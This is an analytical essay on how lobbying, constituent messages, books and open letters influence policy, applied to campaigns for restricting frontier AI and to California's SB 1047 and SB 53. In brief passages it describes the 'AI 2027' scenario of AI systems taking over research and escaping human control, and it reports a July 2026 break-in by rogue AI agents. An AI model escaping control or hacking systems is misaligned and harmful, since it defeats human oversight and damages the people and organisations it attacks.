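The veterans' experiment is the most informative. A disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature briefed members in person on randomly chosen bills, and met 22 of the 24 members assigned to him. A staffer employed by the legislature gave other members the same information, and they cosponsored 26.7% of the bills he briefed them on. Camp and colleagues infer that legislators trust a nonpartisan colleague more than an outside advocate.

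That inference is weaker than the raw percentages suggest. By chance, a disproportionate share of the staffer's briefings were about two bills that were popular anyway. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimated his effect at 4.0 percentage points with a standard error of 3.1, so it could easily be zero. An experiment with the same staffer a year earlier had found an increase of about five points, which makes a real effect more likely. For the veteran, the adjusted estimate is −1.2 points with a standard error of 2.1. This rules out an effect as large as the one estimated in Michigan, but not a gain of two points, which could still be useful to a campaign.

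The two experiments on college funding tested the effect of adding research to a lobbyist's request, not the effect of lobbying as a whole. The lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet in support, but sent a page of research to only some of them. If the request itself persuaded legislators, it would have persuaded both groups equally, and the experiments would have missed the effect.

### Why constituents seem to do better

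Constituents can vote against a legislator, and lobbyists usually can't. Camp and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Alan Yan that compared the influence of the two groups. Phone calls from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. Legislators also expect lobbyists to favour their clients' bills, so they may well learn more from twenty constituents' calls about bullying than from a lobbyist's enthusiasm.

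The experiments also measured different actions. Nearly every member has to choose when a bill comes to a vote, so a small push can turn a no into a yes. Cosponsoring a bill or tweeting about it is optional, and most members never do either, whatever their views on the bill. Lobbyists may also have more influence before a bill's contents are settled, and the bills that Camp and colleagues studied were largely finished.

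Chance could also explain some of the difference. Suppose 150 legislators are split evenly between a group that receives calls and one that doesn't, and half of them would support the bill anyway. Even if the calls do nothing, the two groups will differ by more than eight percentage points about a third of the time. Researchers and journals tend to notice small experiments that find large effects, so the true effects in New Hampshire and Michigan are probably smaller than 20 and 12 points. Camp and colleagues add that legislators hear from party leaders, donors, journalists and voters all the time, and these can't all have large, consistent and independent effects on the same vote.

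The experiments give moderately good evidence that a few messages from constituents can change some votes in a state legislature when few people are paying attention. They give much less reason to expect the same in Congress, where members were already receiving 1,000–1,500 contacts a week in 2013.

### From votes to laws

Even a large effect on individual members changes the outcome only if the vote is close. Suppose a chamber of 100 needs 51 votes to pass an AI bill. Forty members will certainly vote for it, 38 will certainly vote against, and 22 are undecided, each with a 45% chance of voting yes. A campaign gets constituents to call all 22 and raises each one's chance to 57%, the same increase as in Michigan. The bill needs 11 of the 22 votes, and if the undecided members decide independently, its chance of passing rises from about 40% to about 81%.

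The campaign has added fewer than three votes on average, but it has doubled the bill's chances. Persuading just one of the 22 to the same degree would add about two percentage points, because there is about a one in six chance that the other 21 would split in a way that left her with the deciding vote. The result changes drastically with other assumptions:

| Votes needed | Certain votes | How the 22 decide | Chance without calls | Chance with calls |
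|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 40 | Independently | 40% | 81% |
| 51 | 30 | Independently | Almost zero | About 1 in 13,000 |
| 51 | 40 | Under a shared mood | 48% | 57% |
| 60 | 40 | Independently | Almost zero | About 1 in 1,600 |

If the bill has only 30 certain votes, the same calls to the same number of people barely improve its chances, because it needs 21 of the 22 undecided members. The campaign then needs to make more members undecided, which takes longer and which none of these experiments tested.

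The assumption that members decide independently is also unrealistic, since they read the same news and listen to the same party leaders. In the table's shared-mood case, each undecided member has a 65% chance of voting yes if the mood is favourable and 25% if it is hostile, and the two moods are equally likely. The average is still 45%, and the calls still add 12 points to each member's chance. But the bill usually passes in a favourable mood and fails in a hostile one, with or without the calls, so the calls add only about nine points to its chance of passing. If members wait for one another, as in the threshold models, the calls could add more.

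*Writing Your Representatives* uses the two Bergan experiments and the margins of past votes in Congress to estimate how many messages it would take to change the outcome of a vote. The median estimate is 17,000 messages for Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million for Congress, at a cost of about $58 million including the value of volunteers' time. A campaign of about 20,000 messages would have roughly a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress, and would cost far less than the roughly $60 million that a percentage point costs in a presidential race. But the model assumes each message has the same effect, whereas in Michigan 65 calls had no more effect than 22. It also describes a typical vote in Congress, and a vote on an AI pause would probably be less close.

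Winning a vote in one chamber is only one of the steps to passing a law. If the bill in the first row of the table also had a 50% chance of getting out of committee, a 50% chance in the other chamber and a 10% chance of a president's signature, the calls would raise its overall chance from about 1% to about 2%. With the shared mood, they would raise it from 1.2% to 1.4%. The US Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate, so the last row of the table is more realistic there than the first. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes, and this bill would have only 62 even if every undecided member voted for it.

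Bills that become law usually have support from both parties. Page and Ruebeck report that 90% of the laws that passed the House since 2011, and 75% of those that passed the Senate, had votes from at least half of the minority party's members. AI campaigners who brief members of both parties therefore have good reason to do so, even if it is slower than rallying their own side.

The few legislators who decide whether a bill gets a vote may matter most to its fate. A committee chair can hold back a bill that would have passed, and the main AI bills in Congress have not reached a floor vote. Experiments offer little evidence about how to persuade these legislators. Camp and colleagues had to leave a handful of party leaders out of their first experiment on college funding because the lobbyist was unwilling to leave it to chance whether he contacted them.

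## When a single publication changes the odds

A book or an open letter can reach millions of people and occasionally a president, while a constituent's phone call reaches one legislator's office. Campaigners for restrictive AI policy have published a lot since 2023. As with protests, it is hard to tell what any of it achieved, because people tend to write about a subject when it is already attracting attention.

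### An experiment with the news

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, got around this problem by persuading journalists to publish at randomly chosen times. They recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiments. In each of 35 experiments between October 2014 and March 2016, two to five outlets agreed to write about one subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration, climate or jobs. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and randomly chose one for the articles to appear in. In the other week, the outlets published as usual.

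On the first day after publication, Twitter users wrote 19.4% more posts about the policy area, or about 4,400 extra. Over the whole week they wrote about 13,200 extra, an increase of 10.4% on a full week's total. The study's headline figure is 62.7% because it compares the week's extra posts with an average single day's total. The effect had almost vanished by the sixth day. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the views in the articles, though this may reflect who chose to post rather than anyone changing their mind.

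That is a large effect for about three articles from small outlets. A more prominent publication might do more. When the New York Times ran a surprise story on fracking and drinking water, discussion of water policy rose by more than 300% in a day, but King and colleagues hand-picked that example, and nobody randomised its timing. For their experiment, they excluded breaking news and tended to choose quiet weeks. An essay on AI published in the autumn of 2026 had far more competition for attention.

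The experiment did not measure whether any legislator noticed the discussion or whether a bill advanced, and it wasn't designed to test whether readers changed their views. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing that, in four experiments with Focus Online, a large German news site. Among more than 15,000 participants, some read accurate stories and others false ones about crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. The stories had a large effect on readers' factual beliefs but roughly no effect on their political attitudes or policy preferences, at least in the short term.

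These results suggest that an article is more likely to get people talking about an issue than to change what laws they want. That may be enough for AI campaigners, since much of the public already agrees with them. But nobody has run a similar experiment to test whether articles change laws, so the evidence for that comes from history.

### *The Jungle* and the food laws of 1906

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which describes filthy conditions in Chicago's meat-packing plants, is a standard example of a book that led to a law. It came out on February 26, 1906, according to Wikipedia's article on the novel, and on June 30 President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Meat Inspection Act and the Food and Drugs Act.

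Congress received its first broad food bill in 1879, long before the book, according to Young's *The Long Struggle for the Law*. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) attributes the deadlock that followed to rival producers. Cottonseed oil interests blocked one bill in the House in 1892. Makers of two kinds of baking powder each resisted any wording that favoured the other, and blenders of cheap whiskey fought the labels that distillers of straight whiskey wanted. Meanwhile Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, built a coalition of women's clubs, doctors and state officials.

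In the autumn of 1905, Collier's magazine exposed the alcohol and opiates in patent medicines, and in December Roosevelt asked Congress for a law. The Senate passed the food bill by 63 votes to 4 on February 21, 1906, according to EBSCO's *Pure Food and Drug Act and Meat Inspection Act*. Sinclair's novel reached the shops five days later. A socialist newspaper had already serialised it, so some senators may have heard of the story, but it can't have been the main reason for their vote.

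Sinclair more plausibly influenced the House, whose leaders seemed ready to ignore the bill again. After the novel caused an uproar, Roosevelt sent investigators to Chicago. He sent their report to Congress on June 4, according to the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Pure Food and Drug Act*. Young adds that Roosevelt summoned the Speaker and insisted on a vote. The House passed the bill 241 to 17 on June 23, as Voteview's *Key Vote 59th Congress > House > Vote 97* records.

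A food law would probably have passed eventually without the novel. If each Congress from 1905 onwards had a 25% chance of passing one without it (an invented number), there would have been a 68% chance of a law by March 1913. On that assumption, the book's main effect was to bring the law forward by several years, which would have mattered a good deal to consumers.

Law and Libecap tried to measure the effect of the exposés by comparing Senate votes in 1903 and February 1906. In 1903, senators were less likely to support taking up a food bill if their states made a lot of patent medicine or blended whiskey. By 1906, neither industry had a statistically significant effect on the vote, but the strength of the women's temperance movement in a senator's state had one. Law and Libecap infer that the exposés had roused consumers and made it politically riskier for senators to side with the industries.

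The statistics are weaker than that summary suggests. An effect can become statistically significant from one vote to the next without having changed significantly. If the two votes are treated as independent, a rise as big as the one found for the temperance movement would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Only four senators voted against the bill in 1906, but the study classes 29% as not supporting it. It therefore appears to have included absent senators in that group, so its results may partly reflect who turned up. The 1906 vote also came before the novel was published, so the comparison can provide evidence about the Collier's articles but very little about Sinclair.

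The Meat Inspection Act is stronger evidence that a book can change policy. Meat sales fell by half after *The Jungle* appeared, according to Young, which gave the packers a reason to want government inspectors vouching for their products. Sen. Albert Beveridge responded to the uproar with a bill, and Congress attached a revised version to its agricultural spending legislation, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. But the book wasn't the only pressure for the law. *The Progressive Era*, published by the libertarian Mises Institute, argues that the big packers had begun pushing for federal inspection more than two decades earlier.

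Sinclair had written the novel to win converts to socialism, not to get either law passed, and complained that he had aimed at the public's heart and "by accident I hit it in the stomach". Roosevelt distrusted him. Wade reports in *The Problem with Classroom Use of Upton Sinclair's The Jungle* (1991) that the president called three-quarters of what Sinclair said "absolute falsehoods", but admitted that Sinclair had been useful. A publication can evidently lead a government to act even when its leader rejects the author's politics and doubts his facts.

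### *Silent Spring* and DDT

Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), about the damage pesticides do to wildlife, had an unusually traceable effect on government. President Kennedy read excerpts in the New Yorker and asked his science advisers to investigate, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The US Federal Government Responds*. At a press conference that August, he said officials were already examining pesticides, "particularly, of course, since Miss Carson's book". His advisers reported in May 1963, Sen. Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings the next day, and Carson testified in June.

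But the federal government began restricting the pesticide DDT before Carson published. EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975) dates the first restrictions to 1957, when the Forest Service stopped spraying it near water on some of its land. The Department of Agriculture started phasing it out of its own programmes in 1958. American use peaked at about 80 million pounds in 1959 and had fallen to just under 12 million by the early 1970s. Use fell partly because of growing public concern, but also because insects were becoming resistant and manufacturers had developed better alternatives. Farmers would probably have used much less DDT even if Carson had never written about it.

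A ban was less certain to come by itself. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cancelled DDT's remaining uses on crops in June 1972, nearly ten years after *Silent Spring* appeared. The Environmental Defense Fund and other groups spent years of that time in court. One of their lawsuits led to an order that made the EPA begin cancelling all remaining uses in January 1971, and 125 expert witnesses testified at the hearing that followed. Some of those groups might never have taken up pesticides without Carson, so the book may deserve part of the credit for their work, but it clearly did not produce the ban alone.

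### *The Day After* and its most important viewer

On November 20, 1983, more than 80 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. The White House was worried beforehand. In a memo headed *The Day After*, Kevin Hopkins (1983) told President Reagan's counsellor Edwin Meese that the film could significantly affect public opinion.

*Before and After The Day After* found that the television film did not transform Americans' views on nuclear war or weapons and did not mobilise a new movement. Researchers telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the broadcast, and also looked at messages to the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups. The one surprising change was that people rallied behind Reagan, whose arms build-up the film's admirers mostly opposed.

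Reagan had asked to see the film at Camp David about a month before the broadcast, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the film, along with other events that autumn, helped to reverse Reagan's policy towards the Soviet Union. If so, the film affected policy through a single viewer, and no opinion poll could have detected that effect.

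The case for this is thin, however. Reagan had already said in a radio address in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In the rest of the diary entry, which Mental Floss quotes, he concluded that the United States had to do all it could both to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war. New American missiles arrived in West Germany three days after the broadcast, as planned. The film evidently upset him, but the diary doesn't show that it changed any of his decisions.

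### A bill, a demand and a willing official

*The Jungle* had the quickest results, in unusually favourable circumstances. One chamber of Congress had just passed a food bill, Beveridge turned the disgust over meat into a specific demand, and Roosevelt was willing to use his power over the House. Officials sympathised with Carson, but no comparable bill was waiting for a final vote, and the DDT ban took a decade. *The Day After* reached a president but offered him no particular decision to make.

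This pattern is plausible and fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows, but three famous cases can't establish it, because books that had the same advantages and failed are mostly forgotten. Recent research on AI doesn't settle the question either. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 cases in which people challenged AI systems through lawsuits, protests and complaints, but left out manifestos and scholarly critiques because these lacked actionable demands or did not engage directly with specific actors. That was reasonable for the study's purpose, but its data can't show whether a manifesto does better or worse than a lawsuit.

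The same circumstances also make a law more likely to pass without the publication, so a book will often get credit for a law that was about to pass anyway. Like other advocacy, a publication probably makes the most difference while it is still unclear whether the bill will pass.

### AI letters, books and essays

Six publications have been especially prominent in the debate over restricting frontier AI. All have left some trace, though the traces differ greatly in strength:

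| Publication | What it called for | Clearest trace |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months | Senators asked witnesses about it that May; Sanders's office still quoted it in 2026 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Making extinction risk from AI a global priority | European and British leaders quoted it in speeches |
| "AI 2027", April 2025 | No particular law | Vice President Vance said he had read it |
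| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | An international halt | Rep. Brad Sherman held it up in a hearing |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition, with conditions for lifting it | A bill with a similar aim, 11 months later |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier" essays, 2026 | Slower frontier development | A delay at the author's own company |

The pause letter arguably had its best chance of influencing policy in Brussels, where the European Parliament was already considering the AI Act. In April 2023, about a dozen members working on the Act published a reply. They found parts of the letter alarmist but shared some of its concerns, and promised rules for very powerful AI. Like Sinclair, the signatories may have helped bring about something other than what they had asked for. But EU governments had agreed in December 2022 that the Act should cover general-purpose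 AI, and ChatGPT's popularity would have forced Parliament to address the subject anyway. In Washington, where no comparable bill was pending, the letter mainly led to questions from senators. Sam Altman told them that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5.

The extinction statement was a single sentence, and its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address in September 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted it the following month, shortly before he hosted the first summit on AI safety. He had announced the summit about a week after the statement appeared, but he had already discussed existential threats with the same three chief executives on May 24, six days before the statement. The statement probably made it easier for him to mention extinction in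 public, because respected people had openly signed it, but it is less likely to have given him the idea.

"AI 2027" is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and then escape human control. Vice President Vance mentioned it in a May 2025 interview, and he had absorbed the part about an arms race. Asked about pausing development, he worried that China would not pause too. In September 2026, he was still praising cooperation with AI companies over regulation.

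Sherman's use of *If Anyone Builds It* looks more like a success. He recommended the book to his colleagues and said its title told them everything. But he had been worried since at least 2007, when he said in a speech that engineered intelligence might be an even more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons. The book almost certainly did not convert him, but it gave him a prop and a memorable phrase, which may have helped him persuade others.

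The superintelligence statement resembles the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because several campaign groups were asking for much the same thing, and the sponsors cited the July break-in when they announced the bill. The statement may have made a ban sound less eccentric because people on both the left and right signed it. Testing that would require knowing whether the sponsors would have proposed something milder without the statement.

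Dario Amodei's essays are different because he runs Anthropic and can slow some frontier development without asking anyone. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published on November 30, 2026, he announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. That isn't restrictive policy as defined here, since no law requires it. Schiff introduced his licensing bill three days later, but he can't have drafted it in response, and he had already set out his fears about rogue agents in September. Anthropic had also been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, so even if legislators come to share Amodei's view, it will be hard to tell whether his essays or Anthropic's lobbying persuaded them.

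These traces show that officials knew about the publications, but not that any legislator changed a vote or a clause because of one. A publication could still have had that effect, since officials rarely explain where they got an idea, but a mention in a hearing is poor evidence of it.

### A book talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026, to measure whether hearing the argument of *If Anyone Builds It* changed their minds about AI. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions.

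About 180 people came, and 89 filled in both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but respondents had to choose among seven ranges, so a few people moving up one range could shift it by 20 points. Most people did not change their answers. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

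People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of those 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, which is too few to conclude much from.

The audience was far from typical. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question that did not assume companies would be unimpeded. Before the talk, 93% of the matched respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 national poll.

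Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience chose to attend and that people may have felt pressure to report more concern after the talk. They also had no comparison group and did not survey people again weeks later. The survey is decent evidence that an hour of discussion can shift some interested people's estimates on the same evening. But it included no questions about laws, and the German experiments suggest that changing people's beliefs may not change the policies they support.

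### Looking for a shift in the forecasts

Economists often judge how much news matters to a company by comparing its share price before and after the announcement. This method, called an event study, could also be applied to a publication about AI. Traders on a prediction market bet on whether a particular law will pass by a particular date, and the price gives a rough probability that it will. If a book or letter appears and the price jumps by more than it usually moves, the publication may have changed the law's chances.

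Prices move all the time, which makes the effect of a single publication hard to detect. Suppose the standard deviation of a market's daily changes is 1.5 percentage points. If each day's change is independent of the last, the standard deviation over five days is 1.5 × √5, or about 3.4 points. At the usual 5% significance level, a five-day shift stands out only if it is more than 1.96 times as large, or about 6.6 points. Very few publications are likely to have an effect that big.

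If a publication raised a law's chances by one percentage point, the market would shift by more than 6.6 points about 6% of the time. It would do so 5% of the time if the publication had no effect, so the two cases would be very hard to distinguish with this test. Yet one point can be worth a lot, about $60 million in a presidential race by Neyman's rough figures.

Averaging over many publications would help, but a researcher would need about 88 of them, each with its own five-day window, to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of one point. Ideally she would choose the publication dates at random. King and colleagues did this, and needed nearly five years of negotiation and fieldwork to run 35 experiments. She also couldn't tell from an average which publication had mattered.

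A longer window adds noise. The House voted on the food bill 117 days after *The Jungle* came out, and over that period the same imaginary market would have to move by about 32 points to stand out. A five-day window would be much less noisy, but it would have closed well before Roosevelt sent the investigators' report to Congress, so it would capture the novel's later effects only if traders had foreseen them.

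Even a clear jump in the odds may misstate a publication's effect. *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by AI company employees, appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the July break-in, so traders could easily have been reacting to more news about the agents. Comparing the market with one on an unrelated technology bill would control for changes in the general mood of Congress, but not for other news about AI. Publishers also announce books months in advance, so traders may have allowed for a book's effect before anyone can read it.

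A publication can also move a market by revealing information, even if it doesn't change the chances of a policy. If the head of a large AI company calls for slower development, traders may conclude that the industry will resist restrictions less than they had expected. The price would rise even if the company had already decided on its position and would have told legislators privately. An event study would then attribute the effect of the company's decision to the essay.

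Markets on AI legislation exist, including Manifold's on licensing and on federal safety requirements. They cover the right kind of event, but traders bet play money, and a thinly traded market may take days to react to news or jump after a single large bet. A better test would use an active market on a specific power and date, open well before publication, and the researcher would choose the measurement window in advance. A market on a pause might sit at about 2% and normally move much less than 1.5 points a day, so a one-point rise could stand out. But few traders would tie up their money for years to correct a price from 2% to 3%.

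## What AI campaigns have achieved so far

Prediction markets are too noisy to reveal the effect of most campaigns, and nobody has run an AI campaign as an experiment. Researchers can still study individual cases closely, using a method political scientists call process tracing. They list the rival explanations for an outcome, work out what each implies about timing, wording and private documents, and look for evidence that fits only one.

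Suppose a campaign group claims it persuaded a governor to sign an AI bill. For that to be true, she or her staff must have heard from the group before she decided. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called this kind of check a "hoop" test, which rules out a claim that fails it but proves little about one that passes. A memo advising the governor to sign because of the group's letters would be a "smoking gun", which is strong evidence, though the group may have mattered even if no such memo exists. The group's own press release is only a "straw in the wind", because the group would probably have claimed credit whether or not it persuaded her.

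A law that resembles what campaigners asked for is also weak evidence that they influenced it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Daniel Carpenter's similar argument that a rule that matches an industry's wishes does not by itself prove that the industry captured the regulator.

Putting numbers on such evidence is possible but risky. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, imagine a researcher with 12 pieces of evidence, nine for her explanation and three for its rival. One of the nine is a secret memo, which she judges 50 times as likely to exist if she is right. She judges each other piece five times as likely under the explanation it supports. Multiplying these ratios favours her explanation by 156,250 to 1. A colleague who accepts the same evidence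 but uses a ratio of 2 for the memo and 1.5 for each other piece gets about 15 to 1.

López and colleagues suggest counting the pieces of evidence for each side instead of guessing their strength. By their method, a count of nine against three favours the first explanation by between about 3 to 1 and 21 to 1. This is a useful check on overconfidence, but a count can mislead when the pieces aren't independent, as with ten press releases from one coalition.

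### Technologies that protesters helped to restrain

In 2023 Charlie Harrison, a researcher who had joined several AI protests, looked for cases in which protesters had helped to hold back a technology that companies or governments wanted. He spent two to five hours on each of six histories and estimated how much protest, including open letters and other public advocacy, had raised the probability of various outcomes:

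| Outcome | Estimated effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Specific emissions cuts in British climate policy, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, another geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
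| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power | 10–30 |
| National bans on ozone-destroying CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Arms treaties that followed Reagan's move | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

Harrison originally subtracted each outcome's probability without protests from 100%, because the outcome had happened. A reader pointed out that something can happen without having been certain. If a ban had a 30% chance without protests and a 50% chance with them, the protests added 20 points, but the original method would have credited them with 70. Harrison accepted this and switched to estimating how much the protests changed each outcome's probability. Nobody can observe either probability, so the ranges are still one person's judgment after a few hours'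 reading.

Some of these judgments deserve more trust than others, as the two geoengineering experiments show. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight in northern Sweden to test equipment for SCoPEx, which would study how particles in the stratosphere reflect sunlight. The flight would not release any particles. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, published a letter demanding its cancellation. About a month later, Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold, and it never took place. The timing strongly suggests that the letter influenced the decision.

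On September 26, 2011, the organisers of the British experiment, SPICE, postponed a test. The open letter against it came out later that day, so it can't have caused the postponement, though the organisers may have been worried about opposition they expected. When they cancelled the test the following April, the lead scientist gave a different reason, a conflict of interest over a patent application.

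In Kazakhstan, protesters who began campaigning in 1989 forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of that year's 18 planned nuclear tests, and the test site closed two years later. Their role in newly independent Kazakhstan's decision to give up its inherited nuclear weapons was less obvious. American diplomats pressed for disarmament, and an American programme supplied money and technical help.

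Harrison studied genetically modified (GM) crops much more thoroughly, spending 70 to 80 hours on the history and surveying six historians. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep frightened people during those years, although neither involved GM food. Campaigners pushed supermarkets to remove GM ingredients, and several governments imposed national bans. In June 1999, five countries refused to approve any new GM crops, which was enough to stop approvals across the European Union for several years. This happened even though Monsanto, the leading seed company, had spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign.

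Harrison concluded that AI protesters could raise awareness but would struggle to win a pause soon, mainly because they lacked political allies. The protesters have since gained some allies, including members of Congress who are sponsoring a ban on superintelligence.

Harrison's estimates are most useful as evidence that public pressure can overcome money and military rivalry. They can't show how often it does, because he looked for technologies that had been restrained and protest movements that might have helped. One commenter also objected that none of these movements had faced companies that might spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. Harrison replied that potential spending was different from actual spending. He added that biotechnology companies had probably spent more on lobbying in the 1990s than AI companies were spending in 2023, but that comparison is now out of date.

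A further difference is that GM crops needed official approval before farmers could plant them, so opponents only had to persuade enough governments to withhold it. Nuclear power stations also need licences. An American company can train and release a frontier model without a licence, so AI campaigners must first get a law passed that gives the government the power to refuse one.

### California's SB 1047

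California came close to passing such a law in 2024. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test these models for catastrophic risks, submit to annual audits and keep the ability to shut the models down. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The bill was restrictive policy by the definition used here, although far milder than a pause.

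Advocates were involved from the beginning. *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a blogger's account based largely on anonymous supporters, names three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety, Encode (then called Encode Justice), and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group that wanted the state to provide public computing power. The blogger adds that his ex-girlfriend once explained AI risk to State Senator Wiener, having planned what to say on the drive there, and later heard that he had taken it to heart. The New York Times reported instead that Wiener got the idea at salons about AI in San Francisco. If the conversation was decisive, it achieved a great deal with very little effort, but Wiener was evidently hearing similar things from other people.

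California's SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

The veto has at least two plausible explanations. One is that Newsom disliked the bill's design, as he said he did. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

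The other explanation is pressure from the industry and its political allies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Rep. Nancy Pelosi. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had hired a Newsom confidant as a lobbyist, and that Ron Conway, an investor and Democratic donor close to Newsom, had reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. Conway gave more than $100,000 to help Newsom fight the 2021 recall election. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, noted that observers considered the lobbying and the opposition from members of Congress key factors.

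Newsom's later behaviour casts doubt on part of his explanation for the veto. A year later, he signed another bill that focused on the largest developers. If that focus had been his main objection, he should have rejected the second bill too. But the second bill was also much less demanding, which is equally consistent with his stated concern about stifling innovation and with the theory that he was protecting donors. Telling these two explanations apart would require private records.

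SB 1047's chances may have been close to even. Days before the veto, Newsom said that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were (Los Angeles Times, *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, 2024). A politician might say this to flatter everyone who had called him, but if Newsom meant it, the bill was on the steep part of the probability curve, where one more effective supporter or opponent could have decided the matter.

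There would probably have been no such bill in 2024 without its sponsors. They developed the idea into a bill that reached the governor, but it did not end up restricting anyone.

### SB 53 and the value of a defeat

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had asked leading AI researchers to help California develop better rules. Their working group reported in June 2025. Wiener already had a smaller bill in progress, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers and revived the plan for public computing power. In July, citing the group's recommendations, he expanded it to require large AI companies to disclose their safety practices, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

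Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) called the signing the conclusion of a "multi-year campaign" that the organization had led with Wiener, Encode and the Secure AI Project (the press release calls it the "Safe AI Project"). The organization had an interest in claiming credit, but its claim is better supported than most. Newsom had announced a working group of experts in response to SB 1047, the earlier bill that was defeated. The California Governor's Office (2025) described SB 53 as responsive to the working group's report, and KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* also credited the working group with laying the groundwork. Official documents therefore connect each step from the defeated bill to the successful one, which makes this the best-documented case of influence by AI campaigners.

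SB 53's supporters had to give up a great deal. A committee analysis by the California State Assembly noted that the bill, unlike SB 1047, would not require developers to be able to shut a model down. Legislators later removed the bill's requirement for annual audits. They also cut the maximum fine for the worst incidents from $10 million to $1 million, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*.

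SB 53 became law even though trade groups that included some of the largest AI developers urged a veto, which suggests that industry opposition is not enough to stop every bill. Sceptics can reasonably say that it passed because it no longer threatened anyone. The largest developers were already publishing safety policies, and the law mostly required them to keep doing so. Tech Policy Press' *California signed a landmark AI safety law* reported that Anthropic supported the bill and that Meta and OpenAI responded warmly once Newsom had signed it.

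Rivalry between companies also makes it harder to judge what campaigns have achieved. A safety rule can hurt a company's competitors more than the company itself. Elon Musk, who owned xAI and was suing OpenAI, supported SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed. He had worried about AI for a decade, so his support wasn't necessarily tactical, but campaigners can't take credit for it.

California would probably have passed some transparency law within a few years even without the campaign. Federal inaction gave the state a reason to act, and Newsom could gain nationally by appearing to take on the technology companies. It is much less likely that the state would have done so by September 2025. The campaign's main effect was probably to get a modest law passed sooner.

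SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's July 2026 break-in, and Wiener called the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

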